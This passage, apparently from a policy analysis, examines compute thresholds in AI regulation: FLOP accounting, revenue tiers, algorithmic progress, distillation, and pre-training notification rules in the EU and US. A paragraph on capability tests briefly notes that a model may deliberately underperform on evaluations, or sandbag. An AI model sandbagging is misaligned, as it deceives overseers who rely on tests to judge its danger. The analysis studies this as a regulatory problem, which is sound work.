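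New York and Illinois go further than California in some respects. They require large developers to keep a current ownership filing with a state agency, and they allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California caps them at $1 million per violation. Illinois adds independent audits. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations. None of the three states requires a license at any stage.

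Illinois's bill was awaiting signature when the forum made its comparison, but by July Rep. Trahan's office was listing it as a state statute alongside the other two. The FRONTIER Act aims to displace these laws by barring states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on frontier developers. States could still regulate how people use AI.

### What counts toward the total

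Two developers could run identical computations and report different totals, because the laws don't fully specify what counts as an operation or which operations belong to training. Executive Order 14110 counted both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. Heim and Koessler would have every law refer simply to "operations", so that a model would stay covered if chips switched to a different kind of arithmetic. Chips also often multiply and add in a single step, and a developer that counted this step as one operation would report half as much as one that counted it as two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, counts it as two and ignores differences in numerical precision, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

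The larger disagreement is about which stages of development to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, a passage that explains the binding text, counts everything done to improve a model before deployment, while Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pre-training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds a threshold of 10^26, but the pre-training compute alone does not.

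Generating synthetic data, which the AI Act also counts, can matter just as much. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, the forward part of the six in the training formula. A developer that had a trillion-parameter model write 5 trillion tokens of training text would therefore use about

2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^12) = 10^25 FLOP

and would arrive at the EU threshold before training the new model at all.

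Heim and Koessler counted only pre-training compute for three reasons. Fine-tuning accounted for a small share of total training compute in 2024. Scaling laws, the empirical basis for compute thresholds, describe pre-training. And developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting the compute and repeating the tests each time would be a heavy burden. They accepted that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but preferred to allow for this by lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten.

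The burden of recounting is still a good reason to exclude the compute that thousands of customers use to modify a model. But the original developer plans and pays for its own reinforcement learning much as it does pre-training, so the burden is a poor reason to exclude that compute. Including it looks better for current models, though it creates more argument about where training stops.

If only the first run counted, a company could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, release the model and then continue training it. The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by adding any later "substantial modification" to the original run. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to define the term. The rules would also have to specify whether a company that substantially modifies someone else's open-weight model takes on the compute of the original. The EU's guidelines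 cover the separate question of whether a model counts as general-purpose. Technology's Legal Edge explains that a smaller, more efficient variant of a large model keeps that status if the large one met the test.

### Revenue and spending tests

Most of the American texts add a financial test so that a small company that crosses the compute threshold does not face the same duties as Google. The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate test. Its thresholds combine gross revenue with spending on AI development and include affiliated companies' figures, so a developer could not avoid them by splitting itself up.

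| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework and undergo yearly audits |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed outside verifier |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the compute and revenue tests. Suppose Northmere has spent $3 billion of its investors' money and has revenue of $40 million. It would stay in the lowest tier despite training a model at twice the compute threshold, and would become a large developer only when its revenue also met the test. This protects small businesses, but it also gives the lightest duties to a well-funded start-up with few customers, even if it is training one of the strongest models in the world.

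An earlier House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted more companies because it counted only those with revenue above $50 million as frontier developers. The state laws use revenue only to identify large developers. Revenue is easy to audit and reflects a company's ability to pay for compliance, but it has little to do with the danger of a particular model.

### The case for compute as a first filter

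Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. They argue that a regulator needs some way to decide which models to examine, and that the other candidates are harder to use when that decision has to be made.

A compute threshold is useful largely because it can trigger oversight before training begins. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release, but a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run knows roughly how much compute it will take. The developer can therefore put security in place before there is a model to steal. Compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, while capability tests come in many kinds and go out of date. A company that rents out chips could confirm how much compute a customer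 used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

A compute threshold is hard to evade if the architecture and training method stay the same, because a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. A developer could evade a benchmark threshold without losing capabilities by making the model score badly on purpose. Heim and Koessler recognize that better methods reduce the compute a given capability requires, but they regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion. That distinction fairly describes developers' motives, but it helps a regulator less, since the regulator misses the model either way. How fast the compute required for a given capability is falling is a separate empirical question.

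Their last main argument is that a high threshold affects few companies, because large training runs are expensive. At 2024 rental prices, they estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final pre-training run. University groups and most start-ups spent far less than that. But the amount of computation a dollar buys had been doubling about every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. If that continued, a run at a fixed threshold would cost about half as much by late 2026, and the threshold would apply to smaller and smaller companies.

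Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine, and more precise measures to decide what to do about them. Their general rule is that measurements that are easy to take but imprecise should trigger duties that are light and easy to reverse, while burdensome or irreversible decisions need better evidence. They point to similar arrangements in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of the content they host.

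Under this approach, Northmere's planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would oblige the company to notify the regulator, protect the weights and test the model. If the tests find no dangerous capabilities, Northmere can drop the precautions. If they show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks, the regulator has grounds to restrict it, and would have the same grounds if the model had been trained with half the compute. Heim and Koessler make an exception for very high thresholds that affect only a handful of rich companies, where they are willing to let compute alone determine a company's duties. They would not use compute thresholds in most AI law. Discrimination in hiring, for example, depends on how an employer uses a model, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

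Testing can clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, though this takes some time and money, but it can't be relied on to catch a dangerous model that stays below, because nobody is obliged to test it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a high threshold may miss risky models. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25, although the Commission has to learn about such a model first. A regime that relies on 10^26 and has no such power depends much more on setting the threshold correctly.

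### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Two have estimates above 10^26. These are xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 figure is speculative, and Epoch AI thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold. Another 22 models may have passed 10^25. The list does not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately, so a law that treated each version as a new model would cover many more.

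Those numbers are well out of date. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, published in May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. "Notable" models are those that are widely used or cited, costly, or ahead of the state of the art. In December 2026, the highest training-compute estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. About half of all notable models had no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

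Companies usually keep their training-compute totals secret, and outside estimates are rough. Epoch AI's most tentative estimates allow for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction, while the EU and American thresholds differ by only a factor of ten. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that people generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Because McCandlish said "most", the largest Claude models could still be above the threshold.

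An exact count for December 2026 is therefore not possible. Probably at least several dozen models exceed 10^25, because the 33 on the older list are still above it and developers have released many large models since. The number above 10^26 could be anywhere from a handful to a few dozen. Anthropic's disclosure suggests the lower end, because a projection based on spending and hardware trends would have put a leading company's models above 10^26.

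### Who can change the threshold, and in which direction

A fixed threshold falls further behind the largest models as training compute grows. Our World in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every 19 months. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the EU's threshold covered existing models, while the American one was meant for future models. By December 2026 the largest estimate of a model's training compute was more than nine times the American threshold and more than ninety times the European one.

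Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving the threshold in either direction. Better training methods make models more capable at a given level of compute, which favors a lower threshold. More attackers, or a society slow to build defenses, would also favor lowering it. If experience shows that models just above the threshold pose little risk, or if falling prices bring in many small companies, regulators should raise it. Heim and Koessler also read the AI Act as requiring the threshold to move with the frontier, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

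In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on their own companies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that it had still not committed to one, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July, but the threshold still appears to be 10^25.

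In the United States, New York's law gives officials power to make rules, while California's provides for regular reviews of whether its definitions need updating. The FRONTIER Act would let the new Under Secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Its drafters evidently expected the main problem to be that the law would cover too many companies.

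Anthropic now wants a lower threshold. McCandlish said the company called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 has recommended 10^25 for large developers, along with attention to what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. In his account, relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Under the FRONTIER Act, as its sponsor's office describes it, the Under Secretary could not make that change without a new law from Congress.

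## Whether training compute predicts dangerous capability

The argument for a compute threshold is that more training compute makes a model more capable, that a more capable model is more dangerous, and that a threshold will therefore have most of the dangerous models above it and most of the safe ones below. All three claims are roughly true, but a regulator needs to know how closely each one holds, because a dangerous model below the threshold escapes the tests that the threshold is meant to trigger.

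The first step assumes that more compute lowers a model's loss and that lower loss brings useful abilities. Scaling laws cover only the loss. Heim and Koessler note that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least until developers scaled them up further. They also note that an ability can seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Part of the suddenness comes from how people score tests. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent.

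According to Heim and Koessler, the danger from a given capability depends partly on how many people want to misuse it, how well society copes with attacks, and whether it helps defenders more than attackers. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once companies have used it to fix their own software. Even a perfect measure of capability would therefore be an imperfect measure of danger, and training compute is a less direct measure still.

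### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI developer Cohere, made the first full case against compute thresholds in July 2024. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* is a shorter version for policymakers.

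Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. On a public leaderboard of open models, the top average score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to about 77 percent in two years. Cohere's Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with less than 5 percent as many parameters. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, training small models on the output of large ones, and letting models use tools or look things up, all of which add little or no training compute.

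The leaderboard comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure model size in parameters rather than the training operations used in the laws. By the formula C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is parameters and D is tokens of data, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. A small model can therefore beat a large one just because its developer trained it on more data.

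Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will emerge at which scale. Researchers often fit scaling laws to fewer than 100 models. Performance at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been erratic. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about prediction when OpenAI published the losses of its models in November 2026. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

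Another objection is that training compute is counted for a single model, but the danger often comes from the larger system it is part of. A compute threshold treats two models with the same training compute alike, even if only one has had safety training. A product can also combine several models that are each below the threshold, or give a model tools that make it much more capable.

Heim and Koessler replied that the essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They accept most of its facts, including that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They disagree with it about how good a proxy has to be if it is used only to select models for testing. The answer depends on how many dangerous models the proxy misses.

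Some of Hooker's points have not held up well. In 2024 the American threshold covered no known model, and Hooker worried that it would be "decorative", but developers have since passed it. The returns to larger or better pre-training have not run out either. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that pre-training kept improving while most of the attention was on reinforcement learning. Hooker's claim that smaller runs would catch up with larger ones has held up much better.

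### How fast a threshold ages

As methods improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less compute, a trend called algorithmic progress. The usual estimate for language models, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that would have taken 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 but only about 1,000 in 2024.

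If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor r each year, a threshold becomes ten times too high after

t = ln 10 / ln r

years. With r = 3 this is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. Executive Order 14110 set the American figure of 10^26 in October 2023. An ability that would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the methods of that month would have taken about 10^25 by the end of 2025.

The result is sensitive to r, and estimates of r differ a lot.

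| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time until the line is ten times too high | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Small experiments with public methods and data | 3.6 years | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Usual estimate for pre-training | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 9-fold | The same, with an equal gain after pre-training | 1 year | 1.1 × 10^23 |

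The lowest rate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took a published training method and a public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold.

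The highest rate includes a further threefold gain a year from improvements made after pre-training, an estimate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes to Anthropic. The estimate was informal, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure in the last row, though the direction is surely right.

The rates might differ because, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, many improvements save much more compute on large runs than on small ones, so part of the measured progress comes from the growth of training runs and not from new ideas. A developer working far below the threshold would then gain less than threefold a year, and the threshold would become outdated more slowly than the usual estimate implies. Patel and Han's slower rate fits this, although they also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones.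 Direct comparisons don't settle the matter, since *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured yearly capability gains at a fixed training budget and found a range from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale, with a median of about 0.4.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This faster rate should not go into the formula as r, because it describes the cost of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper.

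Even at the slowest rate in the table, an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP now takes little more than the EU threshold. Newer models below a legal threshold have also overtaken an older one above it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, a 2025 model. Anthropic says some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26. Those models were more capable than Grok-3 and used less than a quarter of the compute. Anthropic did not name the models, and the Grok-3 figure is an outside estimate, but the estimate would have to be more than four times too high for Grok-3 to fall below 10^26.

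### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

Progress may also have sped up. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the correct token, so the typical probability rose by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and about 17 percent a year afterward.

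Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage, so each cut is smaller than the last. If compute grew at a steady rate, the curve should slowly flatten rather than break like this. OpenAI must have increased its compute faster than before, found better methods or data, or measured something misleading.

The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favors a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. On this view, much of the break comes from OpenAI catching up, and the steep rate need not last. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, because the sample of code is small and OpenAI changed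 how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

For a compute threshold, the cause of the break matters more than the speed. If larger training runs caused it, the models responsible exceed the threshold by more than their predecessors did, and the threshold works as intended. If better methods caused it, the threshold is becoming outdated faster than the threefold estimate implies. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates, which would help considerably in distinguishing the two causes, but OpenAI has not published one.

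A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in ability. Broad capability indexes show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, which could hide the break in those indexes.

### Gains after pre-training

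Pre-training loss captures little of the capability that developers add in later stages of training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o despite having about the same loss. According to Epoch AI, the leading score rose by about 14 points between March 2025 and March 2026, from 144.6 to 158.6. At that rate, the 22-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, also differ little in pre-training loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages.

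In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected such gains to be limited and thought post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others that had far more pre-training compute. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence then, but reinforcement learning has since grown from a small addition to a major part of training. According to a forum comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, the scale of reinforcement learning for xAI's Grok 4 was almost that of pre-training.

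In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress better pre-training does not explain. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. On this estimate, about half of the progress would have continued even if pre-training had not improved. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

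A law can count reinforcement learning towards a model's total training compute, but a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less to the model's abilities than a FLOP of pre-training.

Compute spent when a model answers, known as inference compute, escapes the total altogether. A developer or user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 2 percent of attempts, and the attacker can easily check whether an attack works. If the attempts are independent, 100 of them succeed at least once with probability

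1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

An attacker can make one attempt or a hundred with a model without changing its training compute. Hooker counts techniques such as repeated attempts among the improvements worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Researchers disagree about how much recent progress depends on inference. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around when developers scaled inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and began training models to reason in writing. These changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch's four measures, a test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the view stated in its title.

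Inference needs chips too, so a person with one server cannot make a million attempts. This limit gives some protection against individuals, but not against a criminal group or a government with money to spend. A safety test with a small budget can also understate what the same model will do for a user who can afford more attempts.

### Distilled and specialized models

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a rival pays for access to the one-trillion-parameter model of Northmere, the hypothetical company whose training run took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and has it write a trillion tokens of text. The rival then trains a 70-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens, including that text:

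- Writing the text takes 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
- Training the student takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total of 8.3 × 10^24 is below the EU threshold even with the synthetic data included, and it is one twenty-fourth of Northmere's. The student will probably be weaker than its teacher overall, but it may keep the ability that worried the regulator. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes this way to stay under the 10^25 threshold and notes that it may fail in Europe, because the AI Act also allows officials to classify a model by its capabilities. Under a law that relies on compute alone, regulators would need to identify the teacher and add some of its compute to the student's.

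Distillation weakens the case for licensing less than algorithmic progress does, because it requires a teacher model. If the teacher was above the compute threshold, the regulator has already had a chance to test it and could attach conditions on who may use its output. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, so someone who uses it to remove the protections from an open-weight model adds almost nothing to the model's total training compute.

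Biology is the hardest area for a general threshold. The xTrimoPGLM model used about six times the 10^23 operations that Executive Order 14110 set as its threshold for biological models. The EU's general threshold is 17 times higher than the model's compute, and the American one is about 170 times higher. Hooker noted that the biological models then near or above the 10^23 line did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, which suggests that the biological threshold was no better at identifying risk. It was also easy to avoid, because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could keep biological sequences just under half of the training data and fall under the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Galactica-120B, a science model, could work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.

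Heim and Koessler, who also doubted the biological threshold, point out that the abilities of specialized tools, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, depend much more on data quality. The state laws have no separate threshold for biology. A license based on 10^26 FLOP would therefore not cover these tools, and lowering the threshold to 10^23 would bring in many laboratories without good evidence that their models are the dangerous ones.

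### Can a revised threshold keep up?

Regulators can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but a falling threshold covers more developers each year, including start-ups and universities. Even a fixed threshold would cover more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold need not fall as fast as efficiency improves, because society may learn to handle a given capability.

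Tying the threshold to the largest known run would not solve this, because the threshold would rise as the richest developers spend more, even while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. Heim and Koessler mention one-tenth of the largest run as an option. Based on the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that would now be about 9.4 × 10^25, which is close to the American figure, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models could still be below it.

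Defenders also argue that new abilities appear first in the largest runs, so the regulator will see them there before they spread to smaller models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, said that the leading language models had consistently used the most training compute. That pattern is no longer reliable at 10^26, because Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models trained below that threshold. It probably still holds at 10^25, since Anthropic recommends that threshold and expects it to affect its own models, which suggests they exceed it. The argument works best within one company at one time, where the methods are the same and the larger run usually gives the better model. Between companies, or across two or three years, differences in method can outweigh a tenfold difference in compute.

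*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a piece in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that a threshold gives developers another reason to economize on compute. This is true, but the added incentive is probably minor for most of them, since saving tens of millions of dollars on a training run is already a strong reason. It matters more to a developer just above the threshold, particularly if crossing it means waiting for a license rather than just filing a form.

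The remaining defense of the compute threshold is that a filter's mistakes are acceptable if proper testing follows. That defense applies only to models above the threshold, so the regulator needs some other trigger to find dangerous models below it.

### Other triggers

Capability thresholds would base duties on what a model can do, such as carrying out a specified attack on a test network without help. They would cover models that gain capability through efficiency improvements, distillation or reinforcement learning, because the finished model is tested however it was made. Their main weakness is timing, since a capability test comes too late to trigger notice before training or security for the weights during it. Someone also has to decide which of the thousands of new models to test.

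The tests are also fallible. Heim and Koessler stress that failing to find an ability does not prove its absence, and that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the result. Developers can choose favorable tests, and a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. METR reported in its November 2026 capability update, which Techkoll cites, that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

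Pre-training loss is a possible compromise, since it reflects better methods as well as larger runs. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. However, Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that such a limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss doesn't measure. Companies also use different data and split text differently, so their figures are hard to compare. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports a limit as one part of a larger scheme but warns that developers could game it. It gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would look weak by this measure because it would predict ordinary text badly.

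"Effective compute" is meant to adjust the FLOP count for the efficiency of a developer's methods. If those methods are ten times as efficient as a reference method, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now. Someone has to choose the test used to measure efficiency, and the result is available only after training.

Entity-based regulation puts duties on a company because of its size, spending or research, regardless of how much compute any one model used. Under a rule for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI development, Northmere would have to secure its systems and test all its important models, including a distilled model or one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule would also cover models that the company uses only internally, and officials could apply it before a training run begins. The FRONTIER Act's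 spending and revenue tiers partly follow this approach, but they apply only after a company crosses the compute threshold.

Rules that apply only to large companies would miss small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, so a developer could train a model above the EU threshold while spending a small fraction of $1 billion. The rules would also miss a biology laboratory, or a group that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. They could burden a large company whose models are harmless, although large companies can usually afford to find that out.

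Combined criteria are meant to cover these gaps. Hooker proposes an index of several measures, including tests for the particular risks that worry the government, with extra scrutiny for the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. Hooker compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income and so changes as incomes change. If developers released 200 notable models in a year, the regulator would examine 10 to 20 of them, which makes the workload predictable. But the number of dangerous models could be zero or 50, and a ranking doesn't show which. A developer also can't know before training where its model will rank, so the index is a poor basis for a license to train.

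The AI Act combines a fixed compute threshold with a power to designate other models. One criterion for designation is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but regulators can count users only after release. Before training, compute and company spending are the only measures available, and using both would catch more models than either alone. Once a model exists, tests of what it can do are better evidence for a decision to restrict it than the amount of compute used to train it.

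## Notification of training runs and how declarations could be checked

Before a training run begins there is no model to test, so a regulator must rely on what the developer reports about its plans. How much officials learn from these notifications depends on who must file, when, and what the filing must contain. The 2024 US draft rule, the EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York differ widely on all three.

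### The Commerce Department's draft rule

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing large models or intended to. In January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified, and that September it published a draft rule for regular reports in the Federal Register (2024). The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defense.

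Under the draft, a company would email the department each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. The notice itself could be brief, because the department would follow it with questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it against attack
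- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done about them
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report it, even if they were not training a model. A cluster counted if fast network links connected its machines and its peak speed was above 10^20 operations per second. Northmere, the hypothetical company planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, has a cluster that reaches that level, with about 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. The executive order required owners to give each cluster's location and computing power. Officials would therefore have known where somebody could train a frontier model, and could have questioned the owner of a large cluster who declared no run.

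The quarterly schedule allowed a company to finish a training run before its first notice was due. If Northmere decided on April 20 to start training on May 1, its 58-day run would end on June 28, and its first notice would be due on July 15. Few companies would plan a run of this size in ten days, but counting the deadline from the decision to train would remove the problem.

The law forbade officials to publish the answers unless the president decided that secrecy would harm national defense. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. The draft did not require a company to wait for a reply before training. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024. President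 Trump rescinded the underlying order two months later.

### The EU's two-week rule

Under the AI Act, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission once it expects its model to meet the compute threshold. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines apply this to the planning phase, because a company has to allocate computing power in advance and can forecast the total.

Suppose Northmere commits its chips to the run on March 1 and starts training on June 1. It has to notify the Commission by March 15, two weeks after committing the chips. If the two weeks began only when the run passed 10^25 FLOP, on the third day of training, Northmere could wait until about the seventeenth day. By then it would have used nearly six times the threshold amount of compute.

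The notice must include the estimated compute and the method of calculation, according to PPC Land. An official can then repeat the calculation but can't confirm its inputs. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that developers of open-weight models must also notify the Commission. The AI Act has no equivalent of the American cluster reports, so the Commission has no separate list of hardware to compare with the notices. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. This leaves some room for argument about when a company "expects" to cross the threshold.

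### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not require developers to notify the state of a training run. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a model, but it does not have to state the training compute. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the original for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the EU instead requires disclosure directly to regulators.

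A model that a company keeps for its own use never triggers the public report. However, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. Northmere, with revenue of $40 million, would not have to send these summaries, so the state might first learn of its model on the day of release.

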